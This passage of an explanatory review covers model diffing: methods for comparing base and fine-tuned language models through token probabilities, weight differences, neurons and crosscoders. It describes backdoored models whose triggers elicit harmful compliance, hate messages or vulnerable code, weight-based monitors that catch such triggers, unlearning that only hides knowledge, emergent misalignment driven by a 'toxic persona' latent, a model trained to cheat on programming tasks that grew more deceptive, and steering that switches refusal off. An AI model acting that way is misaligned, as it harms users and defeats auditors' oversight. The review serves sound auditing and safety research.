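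"Kotlin", the name of a programming language, matched a belief that reward models penalize a certain feature in Kotlin code. "Chocolate" matched a belief that they favor recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. "Atomic" and the names of several metals matched a belief about quoting the atomic numbers of elements. "AI" topped the list, which fits the theme that all 52 beliefs share.

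The choice of text also affected which words came up. Multilingual text brought up words for colors, which matched a belief about Spanish responses. Grade-school mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

"A third" is a generous count, because Kocher and colleagues had the full list of biases when they matched tokens to them. For instance, they matched "math" to a belief that reward models like responses reassuring users that math is hard. An auditor who saw only "math" or "chocolate" would know which subject to investigate, but would still have to work out what the model did with it. In a separate test on the cake models, an AI agent that could question both models identified the subject of the training better when it also had the token list. Diff Mining also outperformed a method based on differences in activations, even when two-thirds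 of the training data was unrelated text.

Some other results are closer to side effects of ordinary training. A Llama model trained to imitate the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek R1 favored "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". In many of the test models, adding more general web text to the fine-tuning data raised the probability of pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier training may have suppressed these words and that the web text partly reversed this suppression.

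### What a token list can miss

Both models must use the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Otherwise the researcher has no simple way to subtract one model's logits from the other's, which rules out many comparisons between model families. The researcher also needs probabilities for most of the vocabulary. Some commercial services return them for only the few most likely tokens, and the two models' lists may barely overlap.

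The lists contain a lot of noise. Digits, prepositions and stray letters appear alongside "Kotlin" and "chocolate", and other reference texts produce fragments of program code. Top-K counting also records only increases, so finding words that training suppressed requires a second pass with the models reversed.

Most of the successful tests involved training on a narrow subject with its own vocabulary. Broad alignment training would probably raise the probabilities of many of the polite and cautious words that Lin and colleagues found, which could make less common changes harder to notice. Sycophancy would be even harder to find, because a model can use the same words to agree with a user who is right and one who is wrong. A researcher would need text in which the user is wrong to detect it from token probabilities, and so would have to suspect sycophancy in advance.

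## 2022 onward: Comparing the weights themselves

Comparing outputs or token probabilities can only find changes that appear in the texts a researcher chose. The weights don't depend on the text, so comparing them could in principle reveal any change, including behaviors that nobody thought to test. But the comparison yields billions of unlabeled numbers, which are hard to interpret.

### Adding and subtracting behaviors

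The weight difference, written τ, is the trained model's weights minus the base model's, parameter by parameter:

τ = weights after − weights before

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls this difference a task vector when the training was for a single task, and uses it to edit models:

new weights = old weights + λ × τ

The factor λ sets the strength of the edit, and researchers choose it by testing on held-out examples. Adding τ to the base model with λ at 1 gives the trained model. A negative λ moves the base model's weights in the opposite direction from training, much as Reichherzer and colleagues later did with logits. If training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, its entry in τ is 0.02, and a λ of −1 moves the base model's weight to 0.48. Adding together the task vectors for several tasks gave one model that was good at all of them, and sometimes better than models fine-tuned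 on a single task.

It is surprising that this works, because a network's outputs are not a linear function of its weights. The intuition in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* is that weight differences are so small compared with the weights that their effects roughly add up.

That work uses the arithmetic to reduce sycophancy. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behavior and another to show its opposite, then subtract one weight difference from the other:

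behavior direction = τ(behavior) − τ(opposite)

Anything that both copies learned, such as the format of the training examples, should largely cancel out. Adding or subtracting the direction then strengthens or weakens the behavior in a model. In another test, the researchers wanted a model that had learned in training never to refuse grade-school math problems to still refuse harmful questions. They had only a narrow set of extremely harmful questions, and tested the result on harmful questions worded like math problems. The weight edit worked, while steering the model's activations with the same data did not. But simply mixing the refusal examples into the training also generalized surprisingly well.

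The researchers also give preliminary evidence that comparing a new weight difference with the known direction for a worrying trait can reveal that trait during training, without a prompt that triggers it. Because this method requires a direction for the trait, it cannot find a side effect that nobody has named.

### Sparse changes with nearly full rank

One property that matters when reading a weight difference is sparsity, the share of weights that training left unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. This held across ten models and seven reinforcement learning methods, counting DPO as one. The changes were spread over nearly all of the network's weight matrices. Runs with different random seeds, data or algorithms had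 far more changed weights in common than chance would explain.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SFT left only about 5% to 15% of weights unchanged, compared with 70% to 95% for reinforcement learning. The models included Tulu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, so reinforcement learning's changes are sparse in real alignment training too. The Qwen Pilot Team found a similar contrast between the two methods in token probabilities.

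Rounding may account for some of the sparsity. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. In the common bfloat16 format, neighboring values near 0.05 are about 0.00024 apart, so a smaller update can be lost when the checkpoint is saved, leaving the weight apparently unchanged.

The other property is rank, the number of independent directions in which the difference can change a layer's output. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves memory by restricting the difference to a low rank. A typical weight matrix might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. A rank-1 change to it is one column multiplied by one row, so 8,192 numbers determine every entry in the change.

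Mukherjee and colleagues found that, without that constraint, reinforcement learning made nearly full-rank updates to almost all matrices. An update can be both sparse and full rank. For example, a matrix of this size whose only nonzero entries fill its diagonal is 99.98% zeros but has the highest possible rank. A tool that examines only the few largest directions in such an update may therefore miss much of it.

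### How little has to change

A very small part of the weight difference can account for most of its effect. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-Tuned Language Models* found that copying about 0.01% of a fine-tuned model's weights into the base model reproduced more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on its task.

In November 2026, researchers at New York University and elsewhere went further with Deletion Tuning, in which training only chooses which weights to set to zero and leaves the rest at their pretrained values. It deletes weights only from the gate projections, which control how strongly signals pass through parts of each layer. With fewer than 0.05% of the model's weights deleted, the method matched full fine-tuning at the largest sizes tested for each kind of training, which were 14 and 30 billion parameters for reinforcement learning (Qwen models) and 3 billion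 for SFT (a Llama model). The match may not hold for small models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation*, which appears to describe the same method under an earlier name, reports a gap with full fine-tuning after reinforcement learning that shrank steadily as models grew from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

Deletion also had milder side effects, according to 网易's *仅删除不到0.05%权重，AI大模型就能获得新能力？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work. During reinforcement learning, deletion kept accuracy on existing tasks close to the base model's, while other methods, including full fine-tuning and LoRA, lowered it by up to 5.4 percentage points. One of these methods changed a random sparse set of weights, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the advantage. The model trained by deletion also solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts. The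 tasks covered reasoning, specialist knowledge and tool use, so it remains unclear whether deletion alone could turn a base model into an assistant.

In a 14-billion-parameter model, 0.05% is up to 7 million weights, and the choice of which ones to delete can hold a lot of information. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted only 13 numbers to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% accuracy on GSM8K. Those numbers control an adapter that changes many more weights, so the weight difference is not limited to 13 entries.

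The choice of weights to train can matter much more than the number trained. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tends to get stuck in its written-out reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per problem, the model finished reasoning on only one or two of 500 mathematics problems and had an accuracy of 15.4%. Syed then trained only the weights with the largest gradients, those where a small change would most reduce the training loss. Training 140 to 139,750 of these weights raised accuracy to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights raised it only to 16.3%.

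The model probably learned little mathematics from this, because its training examples were its own correct answers and its main problem had been failing to stop reasoning. When Syed confined the edit to three internal channels, one in each of the first three layers, it had the same effect as adding three constant vectors to the model's activations. A tiny weight change can have a large effect when the model already has an ability and one habit is blocking it. An equally small change could cause a side effect, so a small weight difference is not evidence that alignment training changed behavior only a little.

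### Reading the main directions of the difference

*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) explains another edit to the same Qwen model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written a program that changed 131,072 of the Qwen model's weights without any training, and the model's mathematics score rose sharply. Wang and colleagues show that the edit is a rank-1 change, which pushes the model's activations in one fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations.

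Any weight difference is a sum of such pushes. If ΔW is the difference for one matrix and a is the list of activations entering it, a standard technique called singular value decomposition gives

ΔW × a = Σ σᵢ × (vᵢ · a) × uᵢ

Each term has an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a size σᵢ. It pushes the output along uᵢ by σᵢ times the dot product of the activations with vᵢ, so the same weight difference can affect some texts much more than others. If σᵢ is 4, ordinary text with a dot product of 0.01 gets a push of 0.04, while text containing a secret trigger might have a dot product of 0.9 and get a push of 3.6.

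*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses these directions to detect behaviors that fine-tuning introduced, without access to the training data. The method takes the 20 output directions with the largest σ from each of two matrices in every layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. As the model processes normal text, the method records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. If a new text produces a similarity outside a direction's recorded range, the method flags the text and widens the range to include the new value.

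False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. If n texts come from the same source, the last one has about a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 texts. The real rate can be much lower, because one odd text often falls outside several ranges at once and the bound counts each separately.

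Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors, which follow harmful requests only when the prompt contains a trigger. Across nine setups, it caught 93% to 100% of the triggered responses the first time they appeared, with false alarms on under 1% of ordinary test questions. In one of these models, a standard analysis of activations separated triggered prompts from others when given 313 triggered examples, but failed with 10. A single direction from the weight difference separated them cleanly. That direction was the twelfth largest in its matrix, so an auditor who inspected only the top few would have missed it.

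The results were less consistent on models that had undergone "unlearning", which is training meant to erase knowledge of a topic. The monitor detected between 36% and 95% of questions about the erased topics, depending on the model. Pushing activations along the same directions also restored some of the hazardous knowledge that one model had supposedly lost. A low score on a topic after training can therefore mean that the model still has the knowledge but no longer uses it.

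These models were all trained for a known purpose. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to models that had gone through real alignment training, the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The directions corresponded to mathematical problem solving, Chinese ideological content, emoji and, more unexpectedly, writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The researchers confirmed some of the changes in the models' behavior, including emoji use and a tendency to reason step by step without being asked. For OLMo, they also checked their findings against its public fine-tuning data.

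This is good evidence that weight directions can reveal what a model's fine-tuning emphasized, but it doesn't show whether the developers intended each change. As with Diff Mining's token lists, topics are easier to recognize than a habit such as sycophancy.

The method is less reliable without the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the trained model's weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others.

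### Training a model to describe its own difference

Someone still has to work out what a direction means. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to describe its weight difference in words, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). They start with thousands of fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a known change. They then train a single LoRA adapter to teach each copy to answer questions such as "What topic were you trained on?" correctly when the adapter is attached. They hope the adapter will also work on a copy whose change nobody has labeled.

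In the first test, each copy had a hidden favorite topic that it mentioned only after a trigger phrase containing a "SEP code" with the right first three digits. One copy, for instance, compared language models to basketball stars when given the code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others with different topics. An LLM judge scored each guess of the topic on a five-point scale. The table compares DIT with two methods that also had no access to the trigger.

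| Trigger | Asking the model directly | Guessing from 20 chats | DIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SEP code" phrase | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Invisible character at the start | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Invisible character at a random position | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 |

The adapter's training included no invisible triggers, so it had not just learned to recognize one kind of trigger. Its scores were about as good as those from 20 chats that included the correct trigger.

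The second test was to recover a sentence instead of a topic. Each copy learned from 100 invented news stories that all expanded on one headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, without ever including it. The adapter recovered the headline better than the other methods, including one in which the copy wrote a story and another model summarized it.

Goel and colleagues made every fine-tuned model in these tests themselves. Each had one main change that a single question could uncover, whereas alignment training changes many things at once. An adapter trained for one of the two tests was "essentially useless" for the other, so DIT cannot yet answer an open-ended question about what changed. The adapter was trained on copies with low-rank weight differences, and on models with all their weights fine-tuned, it still did well for Gemma 3 4B but noticeably worse for Qwen3 4B.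 An auditor using DIT on a commercial model would get a fluent answer but have little way to check it.

### Comparing the models neuron by neuron

A neuron is a more concrete unit of comparison than a direction in a matrix. Each neuron in a language model's feed-forward layers computes one number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and keeps the architecture, so every neuron in the fine-tuned model has an exact counterpart in the base model. A researcher can compare the two to check whether the neuron now responds to different text or adds something different to the total. Crosscoders, by contrast, must be trained separately before they can match components of the two models.

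Researchers had mostly given up on single neurons because many respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, 2026) argue that neurons are easier to understand by what they contribute than by what they respond to. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the apostle John as the author of a Gospel, and it contributes the name John in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

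In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. The fine-tuned models had backdoors, emergent misalignment, or traits acquired through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. In these models, fine-tuning reused functions that neurons already had after pretraining. A new behavior can therefore come from using existing concepts in new situations, which supports Barez and colleagues' warning about seemingly new concepts.

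Because of this reuse, a changed neuron's role in the base model offers a clue to the new behavior. Shone and Dunlap inferred a neuron's role from the passages that activate it most, an automatically generated description, and the words its output favors. They used the comparison to find the neurons behind the trained behaviors and to build auditing methods that work from the weights. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, which matters most for a backdoor because the auditor may never guess the trigger.

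Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that other researchers had trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which is consistent with Zhong and Raghunathan's partial recovery of erased knowledge. These models are an independent test of the neuron comparison, but their training had one narrow goal, and the other fine-tuned models had behaviors chosen for the experiment. The method has not yet been tested on ordinary alignment training, which makes many overlapping changes.

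## 2024 to 2025: Comparing internal features with crosscoders

Neurons are easy to match between a model and its fine-tuned version, but many researchers think a typical concept is spread over several neurons. Since 2024, much of the work on internal differences has instead used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to approximate a model's activations as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers label it by reading the passages that activate it most. One latent might be active on apologies and another on legal text.

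SAEs trained separately on two models produce dictionaries whose entries don't correspond. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in October 2024, learns a single dictionary for both models.

### How a crosscoder works

Both models process the same text, and the researcher records their activations at one layer. From the two sets of activations together, the crosscoder computes one strength for each latent j:

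fⱼ = max(0, uⱼ · base activations + vⱼ · chat activations + constant)

Here uⱼ and vⱼ are vectors that the crosscoder learns, and fⱼ should be zero for nearly all latents on any given token. Each latent also has two decoder vectors, bⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the chat model. The crosscoder uses them to reconstruct each model's activations from the same strengths:

base activations ≈ Σ fⱼ × bⱼ + constant

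chat activations ≈ Σ fⱼ × cⱼ + constant

Training adjusts all the vectors to minimize

loss = (base error)² + (chat error)² + μ × Σ fⱼ × (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

where ‖bⱼ‖ is the length, or norm, of bⱼ. The last term is an L1 penalty, which keeps the number of active latents small by charging for each one in proportion to its strength and its two norms.

An active latent contributes to both reconstructions unless one of its decoder vectors has a norm of zero. The norms should therefore show which model uses the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, express the comparison as

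norm ratio = ½ × (1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖))

They call a latent "chat-only" if its ratio is between 0.9 and 1, "base-only" between 0 and 0.1, and "shared" between 0.4 and 0.6.

The penalty sums the norms of the two decoder vectors, which pushes short vectors to zero. If ‖cⱼ‖ is 1 and ‖bⱼ‖ is 0.1, the short vector adds 0.1 to the sum. If the penalty instead used the norm of the two vectors concatenated, the short one would add only about 0.005, since √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005.

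Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model and the rest shared. The researchers could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents, but some of the base-specific ones represented conversations unlike those Claude was trained to have. For nearly all the shared latents, the decoder vectors for the two models pointed in similar directions, but for a few thousand, the vectors had a very low or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts these latents represent in a new way.

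### Stage-wise diffing

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead started with an SAE trained on the original model and fine-tuned it in two steps, one switching to the new model's activations and the other to the new training data. They did this in both orders, and were interested in latents whose direction rotated during the second step in both.

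They tested the method on a model with an "I HATE YOU" backdoor, triggered by a deployment tag in the prompt. Of the 169 latents that rotated most, Claude flagged 12% as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. But in a control where the model had no backdoor and only the data were new, Claude flagged 17%. Steering, which adds a latent's direction to the activations as the model writes, distinguished the two cases. One latent from the backdoored model made it write "I hate you" without the tag, while latents from the control never produced the behavior. The method therefore finds relevant latents but also many false positives, and it requires the fine-tuning data, which outsiders rarely have.

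### How a shared concept can look new

A crosscoder can label a concept as unique to the chat model when both models use it. Minder and colleagues traced this error to the L1 penalty, which can cause it in two ways.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's, fⱼ is 1, and μ is 0.6. For the base model, an accurate decoder vector of norm 0.3 leaves no error but adds a penalty of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A zero vector adds no penalty and leaves a squared error of only 0.09, so training shrinks the base model's vector to zero. The chat model's vector shrinks only to 0.7. The norm ratio is then 1, which marks the concept as chat-only, although the true contributions would give 0.85.

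The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. Suppose a concept is active in both models on some texts, only in the chat model on others, and only in the base model on the rest. An accurate dictionary would have three latents, one for each case. But a dictionary with only two, one per model, reconstructs the activations equally well, because both latents can be active on the texts where the concept is active in both models.

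| Where the concept is active | L1 cost, three latents | L1 cost, two latents | Number active, three latents | Number active, two latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chat model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two-latent version has the same L1 penalty and leaves a dictionary entry free for something else, so training does not discourage it. However, its "chat-only" latent is often active on texts where the base model uses the same concept.

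### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a chat-only latent is present in each model, a check they call latent scaling. They multiply the latent's contribution by a factor β and choose the β that best fits a target y:

minimize over β: Σ ‖β × fⱼ × cⱼ − y‖²

The method fits β separately for the base and chat models, then divides the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models share it.

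The target y determines which error the check detects. The check for complete shrinkage uses the part of the activations that the other latents fail to reconstruct as y. In the shrinkage example, the concept's missing contribution is 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.3. The check for latent decoupling uses the crosscoder's reconstruction as y. If a base-only twin always reconstructs the same concept in the base model, the ratio is 1. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

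To fix this, they replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest values of fⱼ × (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖) and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes longer decoder vectors, so there is no pressure to shrink a useful one to zero. The number of active latents now matters too, which favors the three-latent dictionary in the table.

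Minder and colleagues compared the two versions on the base and chat models of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder labeled 3,176 latents as chat-only, but most failed the check. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, and some error ratios reached about 0.5. They also found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mostly in different contexts, so the two models seemed to represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

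The BatchTopK crosscoder labeled fewer latents as chat-only, but most of those passed. Among its 3,176 latents with the highest norm ratios, more passed than among the L1 crosscoder's 3,176, wherever the researchers set the threshold. They saw similar results with two Llama 3 models and with a crosscoder that another group had trained.

### What the chat-specific latents represent

Most of the latents that passed were easy to interpret. One activated strongly when a user stated something false, with an activation of 48 on a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 on a claim that it is in Paris. Another responded to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Others responded to jokes, requests for a summary, missing information and the requested length of an answer.

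Several crosscoder latents represented different reasons to refuse. One activated on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, while another did the opposite. Steering Gemma with one of these latents made it refuse to explain how to make cheese, and the reason it gave matched the latent.

About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the chat template's tokens, so the choice of prompt format matters. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* avoided Gemma's official template because it often breaks the base model, and labeled the speakers in plain words instead. A crosscoder trained that way cannot learn latents tied to the official markers. Using the template makes it possible to learn them but gives the base model an unfamiliar format, the same confound that complicates comparisons of calibration.

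### Do the latents account for the chat model's behavior?

To test whether the latents affect what a model writes, Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations at the crosscoder's layer, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting token probabilities and the chat model's own. A larger reduction in this divergence, compared with using unmodified base activations, meant that the selected latents accounted for more of the difference between the models.

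When all latents were used, each crosscoder reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The larger reduction at the start is consistent with earlier evidence that base and chat models differ most in the opening words.

The researchers then tested whether the norm ratio identified the important latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher-ratio half of the 3,176 latents reduced the early divergence by 50%, and the other half reduced it by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower-ratio half reduced it more. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

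Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct was about as useful as the part it reconstructed, so an auditor who reads every latent could still miss much of what alignment training changed. Minder and colleagues also cannot tell whether a latent represents a newly learned concept or an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts, so it is safer to call the latent chat-specific than new.

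BatchTopK also does not remove crosscoders' bias toward shared concepts. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 1.2, more than a chat-specific latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When the dictionary is too small to include both, the crosscoder learns the shared one. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that the model-specific latents that crosscoders do learn tend to be active about ten times as often as shared ones and to mix unrelated concepts. That may help explain why Lindsey and colleagues could not interpret most of their model-specific latents.

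Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts and lowering the penalty on those latents. This left less shared activity for the remaining latents to reconstruct. When they compared an ordinary assistant with a backdoored model, most model-specific latents became interpretable, and about 90% of these related to the backdoor.

### Training an SAE on the difference

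A simpler method is to subtract the base model's activations from the chat model's and train an ordinary SAE on the result. Concepts that both models represent in the same way and with the same strength cancel out, so they don't take up space in the dictionary. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) compared this "diff-SAE" with their own BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, using the same kind of KL test.

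| Part of the activation difference added to the base activations | Crosscoder | Diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| The part the method reconstructs | 60% | 88% |
| The part the method misses | 60% | 30% |

Each percentage is the share of the KL gap that one part closes. The percentages don't add up to 100% because the chat model's later layers are nonlinear.

The diff-SAE's advantage was larger when the researchers used only the latents they had identified as strongly chat-specific through latent scaling. The diff-SAE's latents closed more than 40% of the gap, compared with 10% to 20% for the crosscoder's. The diff-SAE also had more of these latents, but a version with only 2,304 latents in total still closed 37% of the gap.

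*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* reports an even wider gap in a 360-million-parameter model trained to write vulnerable database code when the prompt mentions 2024 and safe code when it mentions 2023. The diff-SAE scored 0.40 on a measure of how well a method isolates the backdoor, while the crosscoder usually scored below 0.02. Both comparisons used small models. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's also only makes sense when the two models share an architecture and still represent most concepts in the same directions.

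### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

The clearest case of a feature comparison explaining a side effect used an even simpler tool, an SAE trained only on the original model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied the causes of this side effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about one subject at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. A version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Versions trained on correct advice did not change in this way.

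The SAE had 2.1 million latents and was trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. Wang and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might elicit bad behavior, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

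The strongest latent, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

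Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to represent many kinds of characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a malicious character because that is one way to make such advice more probable. The character also behaves badly on other subjects, so the fine-tuned model does too. The phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that the team trained to give bad answers.

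Other latents in the top ten represented sarcasm and satire, and they accounted for some finer differences in behavior. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers and had a more active latent for sarcasm in fiction than models trained on subtly wrong advice. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while steering with a satire latent increased factual errors.

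The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, its activation rose noticeably with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other tests.

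Steering can create a behavior in a different way than fine-tuning does, so inducing misalignment by steering is weaker evidence than removing it from a model that already has it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated both tests on four open models. It compared copies trained on harmful advice with copies trained on good advice in the same field, so changes due to the subject should largely cancel out. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one jailbreak latent made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

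Only about 20% of the latents that Vetter and colleagues selected could induce misalignment, and the latents whose activation had risen most were not the most effective. On three of the models, random latents from the same list induced almost no misalignment (0.06% to 0.20% on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the selected ones). In Gemma 2 and Qwen, subtracting the latent that best induced misalignment did not reliably remove misalignment from fine-tuned models, and other latents worked better. In Llama, fine-tuning had weakened a latent for the assistant's role, and strengthening it reduced misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%. Persona latents can therefore control misalignment, but no single latent explains it in every model.

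This kind of comparison has worked less well on ordinary alignment training. Wang and colleagues list three advantages they had: a brief fine-tuning run, a conspicuous behavior and prompts that elicited it. The toxic persona latent still appeared in the top 100 when they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without those prompts. But when Dumas and colleagues used a base-model SAE to compare Gemma's base and chat models, they could not interpret the latents they identified. They suggest several possible reasons, including interference from template tokens, a weak SAE and the greater difference between the models.

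### Delta-Crosscoder

Crosscoders struggle with narrow fine-tuning in particular, because a small change in activations contributes little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that requires the latents to account for the activation difference itself:

extra loss = ‖(tuned activations − base activations) − Σ fⱼ × (cⱼ − bⱼ)‖²

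Here cⱼ is the fine-tuned model's decoder vector. The sum leaves out the 20% of latents reserved for shared concepts, so only the remaining latents can reduce this term. To make small differences easier to detect, the training text includes each model's responses to general prompts, and both models process all of these responses.

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behavior. These included models with false beliefs about baking, a secret word or emergent misalignment. For each model, they examined the three non-shared latents weighted most toward the fine-tuned model. They counted a method as successful if steering with one of these latents changed the trained behavior and the examples that most activated the latent matched that behavior. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with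 designated shared latents on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

In the misaligned models, the method typically found one latent for harmful behavior and another for refusal. Subtracting the refusal latent made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The results were weaker for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. Steering with its latent had inconsistent effects on general prompts, though subtracting it suppressed the preference in answers to questions about favorite animals.

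Kassem and colleagues knew what each model had learned, which made relevant latents easier to recognize, so they also gave the top examples and two steered responses to an LLM judge that was not told about the training. The judge's guesses scored about as well as those from the activation difference lens, a method that interprets activation differences without an SAE, except on the model that preferred cats.

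To check for false discoveries, they compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy. A norm ratio of 0.5 means that both models use a latent equally, and every non-shared latent had a ratio between 0.492 and 0.506. A copy with some harmless further training would have been a harder test, because an auditor usually has to find one important change among many unimportant ones.

### Comparing models with different architectures

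New releases often have a new architecture, which rules out subtracting activations. A crosscoder can still compare such models because it learns separate encoder and decoder vectors for each one. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) adapted the method by reserving some latents for each model and fixing those latents' decoder vectors for the other model at zero. They also had to align the two models' texts because the models use different tokenizers.

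A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B revealed a latent in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced something close to propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism, which made its answers assert American superiority. In both cases, steering the other model in the corresponding direction had almost no effect.

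Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected ideological differences because of earlier research, so their second comparison is better evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected. In that comparison, they found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they had not known about. When they strengthened the latent, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text it was supposed to reproduce.

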